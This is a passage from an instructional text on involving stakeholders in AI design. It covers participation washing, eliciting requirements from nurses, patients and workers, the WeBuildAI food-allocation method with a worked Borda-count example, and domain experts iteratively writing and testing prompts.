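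The plan was for small groups to place examples from hiring, such as unpaid internships, on a scale from "no equity" to "equity", and then write rules for a fictional hiring program called ARIA. With four participants, Munarini ran the whole session as a single conversation. This gave them time to talk at length about their own experience and have unfamiliar ideas explained. One participant later volunteered to help run the next workshop.

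The registration form left out an email field on purpose, because asking for an address might have kept away people who worry about surveillance, so Munarini could not send reminders. Nobody was paid, and the session was not part of a larger event. The other two workshops were, and they drew 14 and 11 people. Three events with different audiences are weak evidence, but organisers could easily try attaching the session to something people already attend and offering a calendar file that reminds them without collecting their details.

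Munarini concludes that diversity among participants matters more than their number. That is sensible for discovering problems, since one person can point out a problem nobody else had noticed, but less convincing for learning how common a problem is or what most people want. Munarini's participants also had no real system to change, because ARIA was invented. One of them did gain influence over the next workshop.

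#### Agreeing terms

Before the first session, both sides should know which decisions are open, who makes the final decision, how long the work will last, what participants will receive and whether they can leave without negative consequences. They also need to agree on who owns what people contribute. The nurses may be happy to write a rubric for their own hospital but object if the software company sells it to forty others.

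The Māori community in New Zealand set unusually firm terms of this kind. Birhane and colleagues recount that in ten days in 2018, its members recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in their language, te reo Māori. That was enough to build speech recognition and spell-checkers, and the community had to take explicit steps to keep companies from getting the recordings. Its rules require any project using the data to be carried out by Māori people and to benefit them directly. The community could insist on this because it held the recordings, whereas nurses who type their suggestions into a supplier's website are in a much weaker position.

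Good terms depend on a good relationship. One researcher told Kim and colleagues about a project that collapsed just before the nonprofit partner was due to start using the algorithm, although its chief executive had been enthusiastic at first. The researcher thought the partner should have attended many more meetings, including the technical ones. Three of the five interviewees said nonprofits were no longer using the algorithms made for them. In another case, the nonprofit never used the algorithm in its daily work, but the research still helped with its administration and benefited the people it served. Through one successful partnership, a researcher met many other local groups, some of which later brought their own proposals.

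These are the recollections of five researchers whom the study team already knew, and no community partner gave their side. Published papers would not fill the gap, since 20 of the 37 projects did not document how they had recruited every group. Papers often leave out which personal contact gave the researchers access, who paid for the work and who refused to take part. The refusals may be the most useful of these details, since they could show which communities distrust AI projects and why.

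### Participation washing

A project that recruits widely can still be accused of involving people only for show. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People participate as workers when they label images or solve the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, often without pay or even knowing that they are helping to train a model. Consultation means short projects that end with no further commitment to the people consulted. Justice requires a long partnership that benefits both sides, and the authors doubt that a company selling AI products can manage one. Organisations may misleadingly describe unpaid work or a single workshop as partnership. Something similar happened in city planning when cities began to require workshops before approving building projects.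 Some workshops were held only for show, and the experts ignored what residents told them.

A sincere consultation can also become misleading later. A company may work closely with people in one place while developing a product, then sell it everywhere because further consultation would cost too much. Sloane and colleagues argue that this dilutes the value of the original consultation. If the discharge-letter program spread to hospitals with different patients, "designed with nurses" would still be true but would mean much less.

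Birhane and colleagues draw a warning from the 1920s, when British colonial governments in Africa ruled through local chiefs, which made their rule look participatory. Today, companies could profit from the data and tools that a community like Masakhane has made and give nothing back. Participants can also improve a system that will harm them or others. For example, better training data makes image recognition more accurate, including when a government uses it to target refugees. A meeting organised by a company cannot replace a democratic decision, particularly about systems that help to enforce the law.

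These arguments show how participation washing can happen, but nobody seems to have counted how often it does. The 2023 survey shows that participants seldom had much power, but not that project leaders pretended otherwise. Asking people only about buttons may be unambitious, but it isn't deceptive if the team is open about that limit.

### The case for asking less of people

Some of the researchers whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed defended limited consultation. One said that full participation would mean having people come to the office and make every decision with the team, which would leave them no life of their own. Delgado and colleagues call this a straw man and are right that hardly anybody demands it, but the burden on participants is still a valid concern. A nurse on night shifts may have an hour to spare for the discharge letters but no time to serve on a committee, and a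 small charity may have nobody to send. One researcher in the recruitment study checks whether a community group has the capacity to take part before asking it to.

Several interviewees also argued that a little participation is better than none, which is often but not always true. Delgado and colleagues reply that it can do harm if it takes people's time and knowledge without giving anything back, strengthens whoever already dominates the group, or prevents a better form of participation. For instance, the hospital might answer a union's request for negotiations by pointing out that it has already surveyed the staff.

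Even the critics accept some consultation. Sloane and colleagues accept short-term participation where nothing longer is feasible, provided the organisers design it for the setting and hear from the right people. *The urban right to AI* treats consultation as possibly necessary but insufficient while others still control the agenda, the data and the criteria for success.

The best argument for consulting people without letting them decide is that the organisers can be open about the limits. For example, a hospital could tell its nurses that it has already bought an AI program for discharge letters, that it wants an hour of their time to learn what goes wrong in those letters, and that the software team will decide what to change and report back within a month. Each nurse can then judge whether taking part is worth an hour. Such a consultation would be a poor way to decide whether patients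 should have to rely on the program at all, because patients have much more at stake and can't easily avoid it.

### Signs that participants could change something

Mushkani proposes a minimum record for any project that calls itself participatory: at what stage people took part, which groups they came from, which decisions they influenced and how their input reached those decisions. Birhane and colleagues offer 17 questions for teams to ask themselves, and several of these work just as well for a journalist, a regulator or a nurse who has received an invitation. Together with the survey findings above, they suggest what an outsider should look for:

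- *The organisation can name a decision that was still open.* "We listened to nurses" does not identify one. "Nurses decided which errors would block a letter from going out" does.
- *Participants could question whether the system should exist.* It is a good sign if the organisation gave something up. In Wikinsert, one of the cases that Elmqvist and colleagues describe, participants rejected automation and the team did not build the features they did not want.
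- *The team could reopen earlier choices.* If people object to the data or to the way the team plans to measure success, there should be time and money to change it.
- *Somebody had to answer.* There is a list of suggestions with the organisation's response to each, including reasons for the ones it turned down.
- *The project leaders did not choose everybody.* A union, residents' group or patients' association picked some of the participants.
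- *People could disagree, and could leave without a penalty.* This matters most when participants depend on the organisation for their wages or their care.
- *Participants have some power after the launch.* They might be able to pause a feature, or require the system to pass their tests before each new version goes into use.

Technical records could make some of these signs easier to check. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a ledger that links each contribution to a change in the system and to a test that anyone can rerun. For example, if a nurse reported that the letters omit medicines the patient should stop taking, the ledger would hold the report, the new line in the prompt, and the results of running the old and new prompts on the same patient records. If a later version brought the mistake back, rerunning the test would reveal it. The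 design is based on documents from four urban projects, and there are no results from real use yet.

An outsider should not rely on any single sign. A missing record may only mean that nobody wrote things down, which is common even in careful projects. A system that did not change may have suited the participants already. The organisation usually writes the records, so asking some participants, preferably including one whose suggestion was rejected, what they thought they were allowed to decide can help.

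## Setting requirements with stakeholders

Requirements are usually the first decisions that the hospital's nurses can share in, but the nurses will mostly bring stories. One nurse might remember a patient who waited at home for a month because his letter said "follow-up in two weeks" and he wrongly assumed that the hospital had booked an appointment. The team could turn this story into a requirement that the letter must say who books each follow-up appointment and must never mention an appointment that is not in the record. The requirement also needs a test, perhaps on a hundred old records, half of them without a booking, and an agreed number of failures that would stop the launch.

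### Methods for finding requirements

The futurist Robert Jungk developed the future workshop to help ordinary citizens make their own plans. Participants first criticise the present, then imagine an ideal future without worrying about cost, and finally work out which parts of it they could achieve. *A qualitative study of patient experiences and expectations around hospital care* describes two sessions that resemble the first two steps, although they concerned people with a chronic lung disease and not AI. In the first session, small groups, including one of patients, listed the causes and consequences of sending people home too early. In the second, mixed groups imagined hospital care in 2050.

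A team comes away from such a workshop with a list of problems, their likely causes and some wishes. For each problem, it can ask which wish would solve it and whether software could help. The team can drop some problems at this point. For example, a better letter won't help much if patients miss appointments because the clinic's phone line is always busy.

Scenarios start from the proposed system instead. In a Futures Wheel, participants write the system in the middle of a sheet, ask what would happen if everyone used it, and then what would follow from each consequence, working outwards in three rings. In empathy mapping, they pick one affected person and fill in what that person would see, hear, say, do, think and feel. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026), teams mapped one person they could relate to and one they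 could not. They then marked each consequence as good, bad or neutral, grouped the results and proposed a remedy for each risk.

When stakeholders suggest a remedy for a harm they foresee, it is often close to a requirement. Nurses might reason that if letters were quicker to produce, doctors would stop rereading them and mistakes would reach patients. They might then propose that a doctor must confirm the list of medicines separately before a letter goes out.

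A session like this can be short. *Forecasting the Impacts of Artificial Intelligence Assistance in Virtual Consultations* reports a 47-minute Futures Wheel workshop in Ireland with two lung patients and two nurses. Each person filled in the wheel alone before the group discussed it, which kept the first speaker from setting the direction. But all four had already helped design the tool, so they were probably less critical of it than others would have been.

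A language model can help fill in the wheel, but its help may not improve the results. Govers and colleagues compared teams with and without AI help in ten workshops with 54 people. The help improved the results for a chatbot companion but not for a program that allocates donor kidneys. Discharge letters seem more like the kidney program, since much of what can go wrong with them depends on how a particular ward works.

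UTOPIA's graphic workers prototyped with cardboard and paper. With a language model, a developer can prepare a prototype in an afternoon, using a rough prompt and ten anonymised records. When someone can explain why they reject a letter drafted by the model, the explanation gives the team a requirement.

The last method, structured comparison of cases, suits trade-offs that people find hard to state as a rule. Participants make dozens of choices, each between two concrete options. The hospital could show nurses two letters for the same patient, a complete one that runs to three pages and a one-page version that omits the routine test results. From enough choices, the team can estimate how much extra length the nurses would accept for a given amount of detail.

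All these methods produce more material than a team can use. At the workshop described in *PREFER-IT*, on inclusive AI for health care, groups split each challenge into smaller problems, clustered them, voted with stickers where they could not agree on priorities, and wrote short problem statements. The organisers had chosen the three challenges beforehand, so participants could only vote on priorities within them. Voting also favours common, minor problems over rare, serious ones. Every nurse has seen a clumsy sentence, but perhaps only one has seen a letter with the wrong patient's name on it, and that problem should be a priority even if it gets few votes.

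### Why AI makes this harder

Because a language model's outputs vary, it might print the patient's name correctly in only 997 of 1,000 letters. Elmqvist and colleagues point out that nobody can fully specify such behaviour beforehand, so stakeholders have to keep deciding what performance is acceptable. A requirement such as "The letter must list every changed medicine" is therefore incomplete until somebody specifies how often the program may fail.

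Checking a failure rate takes more letters than most people expect. If the nurses read 300 letters chosen at random and find no missing medicine, they can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1 in 100. To be equally confident that it is below 1 in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 letters with no failures. It may be better to prevent the most dangerous mistakes without relying on the model. Ordinary code could copy the list of medicines from the record into the letter, and the model could write only the text around it.

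People also cannot easily say what they want from a system they have never seen fail. A nurse who has read only letters by human colleagues, for example, is unlikely to think of prohibiting invented appointments. Some preferences may emerge only when people use the system. Elmqvist and colleagues had pairs of professional designers try a tool that generated visual concepts. The designers welcomed its suggestions during fast early brainstorming but preferred to work without them later, when they had to judge and refine ideas, a distinction nobody had specified in advance.

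A Danish weather company showed farmers forecast maps with probabilities. The forecasts were more accurate, but the maps were blurred and looked worse to people used to a sharp weather radar, so the company redrew them as a compromise. If an interviewer had asked a farmer what a forecast should do, the farmer would probably have said "be right", which would not have revealed the problem.

#### How examples steer ideas

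Showing stakeholders examples can help them state requirements, but it also has drawbacks. In *Configuring AI for Exploratory Learning*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of asking American educators how AI should support schoolchildren who are exploring careers. They began with open questions and a whiteboard. The educators could explain what their pupils needed, but not what they would want to set or change in an AI system. One participant in the later study said, "I don't have enough AI knowledge to know" the ways it could help.

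The researchers then drew storyboards of possible uses. These made AI's abilities clearer, but the educators' ideas often stayed close to the pictures. For the third version, the researchers made a short video and an online board on which participants could move, rename, reject or add cards for the jobs an AI system might do. They also showed how customers, servers and kitchen staff divide the work in a restaurant, to give participants a familiar model for dividing up a system's work.

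In the main study, 15 educators first talked about their own work, then watched the video, and then designed something on the board. Chen and colleagues recorded when each central idea first appeared and what the researchers had already shown by then. Evidence for two of the four main findings appeared before the video: educators wanted to control how the AI personalised its help and whether it kept information about a pupil for later sessions. Evidence for the other two, about when the AI should draw conclusions about a pupil's interests and what it should pass on to adults, appeared only after the video.

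The record does not show that the video caused the later ideas, because the opening questions did not cover everything in it. No one compared educators who saw the examples with educators who did not, and only a few people saw the storyboards. The size of the steering effect is therefore unknown. The finished boards suggest that people can go beyond the material they are given if it allows them to. On the 12 completed boards, participants made an average of about nine cards of their own. One educator kept the "memory keeper" card that the researchers had supplied, while another rejected it because of school rules on pupils' data. A third proposed that pupils download their own notes and upload them next time.

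The hospital could copy this with fairly little effort. It would ask the nurses what goes wrong before showing them anything, then show them several very different letters instead of one polished example, and note when each idea first came up. If nurses ask for a warning about interacting medicines before seeing the demonstration, that is good evidence of a need, and much stronger evidence than if they like a warning the developers showed them.

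### Factory workers and Wikipedia editors

In two of the five cases that Elmqvist and colleagues describe, people ended up turning down something the technology could have offered. At the LEGO Group, quality workers measure bricks to catch production errors. Researchers visited them at work, interviewed them and held sessions modelled partly on future workshops. These early activities led to the idea of using AI to guide the measurements. The designers then demonstrated several ways of showing the guidance, including augmented-reality glasses, projections and ordinary displays.

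The workers rejected the glasses and suggested ordinary computer screens instead. After further experiments, the team settled on a screen built into the table top. The team also learned in the workshops that many errors came from almost symmetrical bricks, which are easy to measure the wrong way round. The system therefore had to recognise which brick was on the table and which way it was lying, and then show arrows where the worker should measure. The team trained the model on many artificial images of the difficult bricks.

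The glasses would also have been harder to build, because the model had more trouble recognising a brick in someone's hand than one lying still. Elmqvist and colleagues do not say why the workers disliked the glasses, but a later team would need to know. If they were too heavy, lighter ones might be welcome in five years, but not if the workers felt watched.

Many Wikipedia articles have no links leading to them, so readers rarely find them. The Wikinsert tool estimates where in other articles a link would fit and colours those sentences on the page. In discussions with the researchers, Wikipedia's editors chose to leave every edit to a person rather than have a more automatic tool insert the links. A requirement that the tool never edit is unusually easy to guarantee for an AI system, because the team can give the tool no means of editing, and the guarantee then holds however badly the model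 performs.

The Wikipedia case is weaker evidence of what participation adds than it first appears. Its user study involved five editors, who had all already helped develop AI for Wikipedia. Wikipedia's AI strategy also puts volunteers first, so a tool that edited by itself would have been hard to introduce even without stakeholder participation.

Elmqvist and colleagues conclude from their five cases that early involvement saves money by preventing rework. That is plausible, particularly for the glasses, but they chose cases that one of them already knew and present the cases as illustrations. Nobody followed the LEGO workers for longer to see whether they made fewer mistakes.

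### Heart-failure patients redesign a tool

Patients in medical AI projects usually comment on a tool that already exists. In *Strategic Patient Involvement in Medical AI Co-Design*, Arbelaez Ossa, Boonstra and colleagues (2026) wanted to see what patients would do with more influence. A European project was developing a program to predict cardiovascular risk, including whether someone who comes to an emergency department can safely go home. The researchers invited 11 people with heart failure to help design it. The patients took an online course and attended a webinar on AI, then met in person for five sessions over two days. In the last task, two groups worked separately to design their ideal tools.

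At first the patients behaved as they were used to, reacting to what others had made. Later they changed the tool's purpose. Both groups turned a program for clinicians into one for patients, and their designs had several other features in common:

- The tool should consider the whole person, beyond the medical measurements taken in an emergency.
- It should describe the risk in words and say what to do next, instead of giving a number.
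- It should give no prediction when the model cannot make a reliable one.
- Patients should choose how much explanation they see.
- Because the prediction concerns their own risk of dying, the design should protect them from learning it in a frightening way.

Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues take the agreement between the groups as a sign that patients can produce coherent specifications. The agreement is encouraging, but the groups were not fully independent. They had taken the same course, and the researchers had built the sessions around published principles for trustworthy medical AI, including robustness and explainability. Those principles may have influenced the wish to withhold unreliable predictions. The change of audience and the concern about fear more likely came from the patients themselves.

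These designs are also not yet specifications that a programmer could follow. Somebody still has to decide how unreliable a prediction must be before the tool withholds it, and where "moderate risk" ends and "high risk" begins. A doctor deciding whether to send someone home may also need the number that patients would prefer not to see, so the project might need two tools or two views of one tool. The researchers plan to use the designs in the project, but it is too early to know the result.

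### WeBuildAI: stakeholders build an allocation rule

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), the food-donation project mentioned earlier, provides the most complete method for turning people's views into a working rule. The researchers worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh. When a shop has food about to expire, the nonprofit's dispatchers choose a charity to receive it, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations and tended to choose whatever was convenient. As a result, 20% of the charities received 70% of the donations.

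The nonprofit wanted an algorithm to share the food more fairly and reduce the dispatchers' workload. The main trade-off was between need and distance. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest charity saves driving but tends to miss the poorest people.

#### From choices to a personal model

The 23 participants were staff, volunteers, donors and people from the receiving charities. The researchers gave them eight factors to consider: travel time, the charity's size, local access to fresh food, local income, the local poverty rate, weeks since the last donation, donations in the past three months, and the type of food. The factors came from the researchers' earlier interviews for *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services* (Lee, Kim and Lizarondo). They kept the factors that people had mentioned most often and that had reliable data, and left out charities'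 addresses and types so that stereotypes would not influence the answers.

In the first session, each participant saw 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary charities and chose which should get the donation. A program then estimated how much weight the person gave to each factor. It assumed that the person gives each charity a score

*u* = β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + … + β₈*x*₈,

where the *x* values describe the charity and the β values are that person's weights. People are not perfectly consistent, so the model adds some random variation to each score. If the variation is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the probability of choosing charity A over charity B is

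P(A over B) = Φ((*u*(A) − *u*(B)) / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The program looks for the weights that best fit the choices the person made.

Suppose a volunteer's weights are −1.5 for travel time and 2 for poverty, with both factors scaled from 0 to 1. A nearby charity in a comfortable area (travel 0.2, poverty 0.1) scores −0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1. A charity further away in a poorer area (travel 0.6, poverty 0.5) scores −0.9 + 1.0 = 0.1. If σ is 1, the model gives a probability of about 56% that this volunteer chooses the poorer area, only slightly more likely than not.

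In the second session, participants wrote a scoring rule by hand, giving points to each factor. Thirteen then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their first model. Finally, participants compared the two models without knowing which was which and picked the one that represented them better. Of the 15 who reached this step, ten chose the model trained on their choices and five chose their own rule. On 50 new pairs, the trained models predicted people's choices correctly 83% of the time on average and the handwritten rules 78%, although one trained model was right only 56% of the time, barely above chance.

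Writing a rule and choosing between cases did not always bring out the same views. One member of staff favoured poor areas when writing a rule but travel time when choosing between cases, because the cases reminded her of daily operations. She kept the model based on her choices. The director of a shelter kept his rule, although it was right 76% of the time and his trained model 90%, because he thought that policy should follow from principles. Using only one of these methods is therefore likely to affect the requirements that stakeholders set.

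#### From personal models to a group decision

For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the charities that could take it. The system combines the rankings with a Borda count, a voting method that gives *m* − *k* points to the option in position *k* out of *m*. With three options, the first gets 2 points, the second 1 and the third 0.

All but one participant thought some groups should count for more than others. On average, they gave the nonprofit's staff 46% of the vote, the charities 24%, the volunteers 19% and the donors 11%. The system divides each group's votes equally among its members' models. For simplicity, the invented example below assumes that everyone in a group agrees. A is a nearby pantry in a well-off area, B a shelter at a medium distance, and C a distant pantry in a very poor area.

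| Group | Votes | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | A, B, C | 92 | 46 | 0 |
| Charities | 24 | C, B, A | 0 | 24 | 48 |
| Volunteers | 19 | B, C, A | 0 | 38 | 19 |
| Donors | 11 | C, B, A | 0 | 11 | 22 |
| Total | 100 | | 92 | 119 | 89 |

B wins, although only the volunteers put it first and A has far more first-place votes. A Borda count often favours an option that most people find acceptable. The result also depends on the weights. If each group had one vote, B and C would tie with 5 points each.

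The system showed a dispatcher the top twelve charities, how each group had ranked them and which factors stood out. The dispatcher made the final choice. Participants liked this, since a dispatcher might know things that are not in the data. One employee gave the example of a charity whose people love peaches and make peach pies.

#### Results, and what became of the rule

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tested the finished rule on 1,760 past donations. The less-favoured half of the charities would have received about 20% of the donations, compared with about 5% under the dispatchers. The Gini index, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 100 for complete inequality, fell from 68 to 42. Across donations, the median poverty rate of the recipient's area rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, and the median distance fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles.

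This was a simulation in which volunteers could not decline trips and charities could not turn down food. Engineers working alone might have written a rule that did as well just by giving extra weight to poverty and to long gaps between donations. The stakeholders' more distinctive contribution was deciding how to balance these aims, and no simulation can show whether that balance was right.

The nonprofit learned some things from the process that no test on past data could have revealed. Employees found that they disagreed about whether large charities should come first. They had also assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives, but only some did. Participants generally trusted the algorithm more afterwards, but one volunteer trusted the nonprofit less, because its staff gave little weight to the poverty measures that mattered most to her.

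There seems to be no public evidence that dispatchers ever used the rule for live donations. The team had built it into the nonprofit's existing software, but participants in the study tried it on a researcher's laptop. Its best-documented later use is as research data. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) used the models of 18 stakeholders to test a method for inferring how a decision-maker weighs different people's interests. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) used 45 choices from each of 19 participants.

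Part of the idea may have survived in practice. Food Rescue Hero, the software platform that grew out of 412 Food Rescue, describes a later tool that recommends charities to dispatchers in *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution*. The tool considers which charities have gone a long time without a donation and which serve areas where many people lack food. Both factors resemble WeBuildAI's, but this does not show that the participants' models or votes went into the tool, and the nonprofit could easily have thought of these factors by itself.

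### When requirements work fails

Requirements work can come too late to change a system's purpose. Patients in AI4HF, a European project on AI for heart failure, wanted more than a tool to calculate their risk of hospitalisation or death, since such tools already exist. They also wanted advice about symptoms such as breathlessness, according to a July 2025 press release on AlphaGalileo. The European Society of Cardiology reports that the third round of sessions collected feedback on a first version of the risk prediction tool, especially its visual design. The project may still add the advice, but not as a result of feedback on the tool's appearance.

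A team can start by asking whether anyone wants the system. Workshops on predicting which people with dementia will need psychiatric care opened with this question. *Communicating the risk of psychiatric in-patient or enhanced community care in dementia* reports that everyone in the first two groups was in favour, but the health professionals saw a benefit only if services could offer help to the people at high risk. That is a requirement for the health service that no change to the software could meet.

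Other projects collect good stories but have no way to turn them into specifications. The heart-failure patients warned that funding and rules often keep patients' ideas out of the finished tool. *Integrating participatory research and literature review* describes one way to handle the technical part of this problem. After a literature review and a workshop with patients, clinicians and experts in ethics and law, requirements engineers drafted a list of requirements for AI in heart-failure care. A mixed team reviewed the list several times and ended up with 25 requirements. Some became software specifications, and others became guidelines for using the system, which makes sense for requirements that code cannot enforce.

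The hospital could do the same on a small scale by keeping a table with the nurse's story, the requirement, the test, the acceptable failure rate and the name of the person responsible. The nurse who told the story should check the requirement, because it is easy to lose the point when turning a story into a requirement. For example, a program could satisfy "Improve clarity about follow-up", which seems a fair summary of the missing appointment, and still let patients believe that somebody had booked one.

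Sometimes the right people aren't free. Elmqvist and colleagues struggled to get LEGO's workers away from production for creative sessions because the factory was short of staff. For *End User Needs and Perspectives for a Digital Opioid Safety Tool*, all seven interviewed patients came to a two-hour workshop, but five of the 13 clinicians had scheduling conflicts. In WeBuildAI, eight of the 23 participants dropped out after the first session or two because their jobs or schedules changed. The final rule still included votes from their models, which were based on about an hour of answers that they never had a chance to correct.

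## Writing prompts with domain experts

Someone still has to give the language model the hospital's requirement about appointments, usually as a line in the prompt, such as "For each follow-up appointment, state who books it". A nurse can write that line as well as a developer can, and she is more likely to notice that it doesn't work for patients whose care home books all their appointments. Her line affects only this program, unlike the principles written by the public that some developers use to train a model.

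### What a prompt can and cannot change

By editing a prompt, an expert can change an answer's content, tone, limits and the order of its parts. Szymanski, Wimer and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expertise in LLMs*, worked with American dietitians to change all four in GPT-4's explanations of packaged foods for shoppers.

Twelve dietitians each rated 15 explanations written by GPT-4, three for each of five products. The simplest prompt contained only the product's name and size. The second added the nutrition label and ingredients, and the third also added a shopper's dietary goals. Average accuracy, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.77 to 4.23 and then 4.40. The dietitians still had many objections, including that GPT-4 recommended substitutes that no shop sold and credited a soup with "a healthy dose" of fibre without explaining why.

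The researchers turned these objections into a long prompt. Six of the dietitians then revised it in two 90-minute group sessions. Whenever a group agreed on a change, the researchers made it on a shared screen and everyone read the new answer. The finished prompt included instructions of all four kinds:

- *Content:* give nutrients in grams or milligrams instead of percentages, convert sugar into teaspoons, and name real brands as substitutes.
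- *Tone:* write at a fifth-grade reading level and avoid buzzwords. The dietitians also tried a second-grade level, but it left out too much.
- *Limits:* give no medical advice, and mention allergens only if they matter to this shopper.
- *Order:* start with whether the product is suitable and why, then list benefits and drawbacks under separate headings.

One of the group's instructions was to identify foods that shoppers could buy with SNAP or WIC, two US programmes that help people on low incomes buy food, but GPT-4 could not do this correctly. A prompt cannot make up for facts that the model doesn't have, so the assistant would need a current list of eligible products to look up, just as the discharge letters need a complete record of the patient's medicines.

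The dietitians thought the new answers were much better, but they had helped write the instructions and looked at only three products. No one compared the old and new answers blind, and no shoppers took part.

### The working loop

A reliable routine for writing a prompt is to draft it, run it on a set of test cases, inspect the outputs, revise the prompt and record why. People are tempted to change a line and check only one new answer because this takes seconds, but it is less reliable. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) presents a tool for developing the prompt and the test cases together, using the example of a bank's chatbot that should answer only financial questions.

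1. The tool generates questions that the chatbot may handle badly under the current prompt. One asks how to manage a credit score while applying for jobs. The chatbot refuses to answer because it classes the question as one about employment.
2. The user marks the refusal as incorrect and writes down the reason, which is that the bank should answer questions about credit scores even if the customer mentions a job.
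3. The tool generates three similar questions, and the user judges the chatbot's answers to them. If some are fine, the user may need to make the reason more specific.
4. The tool suggests a new line for the prompt, which the user can accept, edit or reject.
5. The tool runs the new prompt on every test case collected so far and shows the old and new answers side by side. An LLM judge marks them first, and the user can overrule it.

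The test cases stay in the set, so the team can check every later change against them. Someone who finds an odd line about credit scores a year later can read the written reason for it before deciding whether to delete it. A team could do all this in a spreadsheet, without special software.

Common practice seems less careful. Lee and Kahng interviewed five people who build such applications. One described three developers entering about 100 queries over an hour or two and keeping the prompt if the answers looked good. Another could get proper human review only about once a month.

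To test the tool, Lee and Kahng asked 16 university students to write prompts for moderating comments on a campus forum and a restaurant review site. Each student used the full tool for one site and a plain prompt editor for the other, with up to ten minutes for each. The students then labelled 20 real comments as acceptable or problematic. Lee and Kahng compared these labels with the model's decisions using the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match. The average score was 0.69 with the full tool and 0.56 with the plain editor.

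The students saved about four versions of the prompt with either tool, so the full tool seems to have led to better revisions rather than more of them. With it, their test sets grew to 14 cases on average, compared with 8 in the plain editor, and 52% of the cases exposed a mistake, compared with 27%. But the full tool also suggested wording for the prompt, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the test cases. Seeing more examples may also have changed what the students considered acceptable, an effect called criteria drift. The students also made up their own rules, which is easier than writing down a profession's.

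### An objection worked through

Dietitians working with Szymanski and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 sometimes warned people on low-sodium diets against foods that met the federal guideline for "low sodium". The obvious fix is to define "low" in the prompt. The researchers' template defined it for all nutrients as less than 5% of the recommended daily value, and "high" as 20% or more. The US daily value for sodium is 2,300 mg, so a food with less than 115 mg per serving would count as low in sodium.

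Suppose the team has four test cases, and a dietitian has written the right answer to each. The cases and results here are invented.

| Test case | Sodium per serving | Right answer | Old prompt | Prompt with the 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crackers, low-sodium diet | 90 mg (4%) | Suitable | Unsuitable (wrong) | Suitable |
| Canned soup, low-sodium diet | 770 mg (33%) | Unsuitable | Unsuitable | Unsuitable |
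| Canned beans, low-sodium diet | 130 mg (6%) | Suitable | Suitable | Unsuitable (wrong) |
| Ordinary yoghurt, lactose intolerance | 60 mg (3%) | Unsuitable | Unsuitable | Unsuitable |

Both prompts get three out of four answers right, but the total doesn't show that the new rule fixed the answer for the crackers and broke the one for the beans. Under US labelling rules, a producer can call a food "low sodium" at up to 140 mg per serving, which is about 6% of the daily value. The 5% rule is therefore stricter than the definition behind the dietitians' objection. If the team changes the line to "Sodium is low at 140 mg or less per serving", all four answers should be right. The real dietitians suggested a similar solution, uploading the official guidelines for such label claims, which helped the assistant classify foods correctly.

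The team should then record the change, perhaps like this: "The sodium limit follows US label rules. We added it after an objection about crackers. The general 5% rule fails on beans." Without this note, a colleague might later replace the sodium rule with the general one to simplify the prompt. Because a model's answers vary, the team should also run each case several times before concluding that a change has fixed or broken anything.

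### Maths tutors write prompts for a textbook

*PromptHive* (Reza, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2024) measured whether hints in an online maths course helped anyone, which the dietitians' project did not do for its answers. PromptHive is a tool for writing prompts together. Users can try a prompt on randomly chosen problems, compare the results of different versions and copy prompts from a shared library.

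The ten tutors were students or recent graduates who had previously written hints by hand for the same tutoring system. Each first wrote a general prompt to produce hints for a whole college algebra textbook. They then divided up its 59 lessons and checked whether the general prompts worked for each one. They kept a general prompt unchanged for eight lessons and adapted one for the other 51. They worked in 90-minute group sessions and rated the mental workload at 27 out of 100, compared with 55 for writing hints by hand.

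In the trial, college students took a short test, worked through problems with either the PromptHive hints or the old handwritten ones, and took the test again. Among the 225 who completed at least one lesson, scores rose by 8.1 percentage points with the PromptHive hints and 7.5 with the handwritten ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but a trial of this size could miss a modest difference in how well the hints work.

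As with the therapy chatbot, nobody tested a prompt written without the experts, so the trial cannot show what the tutors' knowledge added.

Reza and colleagues estimate that PromptHive cut the time for writing hints by a factor of 30. The tutors' group sessions add up to about 15 hours of work. Two of the researchers then spent almost ten hours between them correcting the formatting and answer types for just the 80 problems in the trial. A whole textbook would need more corrections, so the real saving is probably smaller. Reza and colleagues suggest that the editors who make such corrections should help write the prompt. The hospital could likewise invite whoever will have to fix the faulty letters.

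### How non-experts go wrong

*Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) studied how people without AI expertise write prompts. According to a summary on the website Chuniversiteit, ten people had to make a plain recipe chatbot act like a professional chef who guides an amateur through a dish, makes jokes, explains difficult ideas simply and checks that each step is finished. All ten managed to revise the prompt, but they worked haphazardly and drew general conclusions from single outputs. They also expected the model to take instructions the way a person would.

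A single output can make an instruction look better or worse than it is. If an instruction works seven times out of ten, three people in ten will see it fail on the first try and may delete it, while the other seven will think it is reliable. PromptHive's buttons for random problems make it easy to check more than one output. One tutor also reran the same prompt unchanged, which is a good way to see how much the answers vary.

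People may also misunderstand what kind of system they are instructing. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), 16 people asked AI assistants for help with unfamiliar software. One thought the assistant worked like a search engine. Only two broke the task into steps and got the results they wanted. Others dismissed the prompting guidelines as unnecessary.

Experts also sometimes write for the wrong audience. A PromptHive tutor who taught seventh-grade maths wrote a prompt for special-education students, although the textbook was for college, and the final version still mentioned those students. But the tutor said that a colleague's prompt, addressed to a college professor, was a reminder of who the students were. This is a good reason to have experts write side by side and read each other's prompts.

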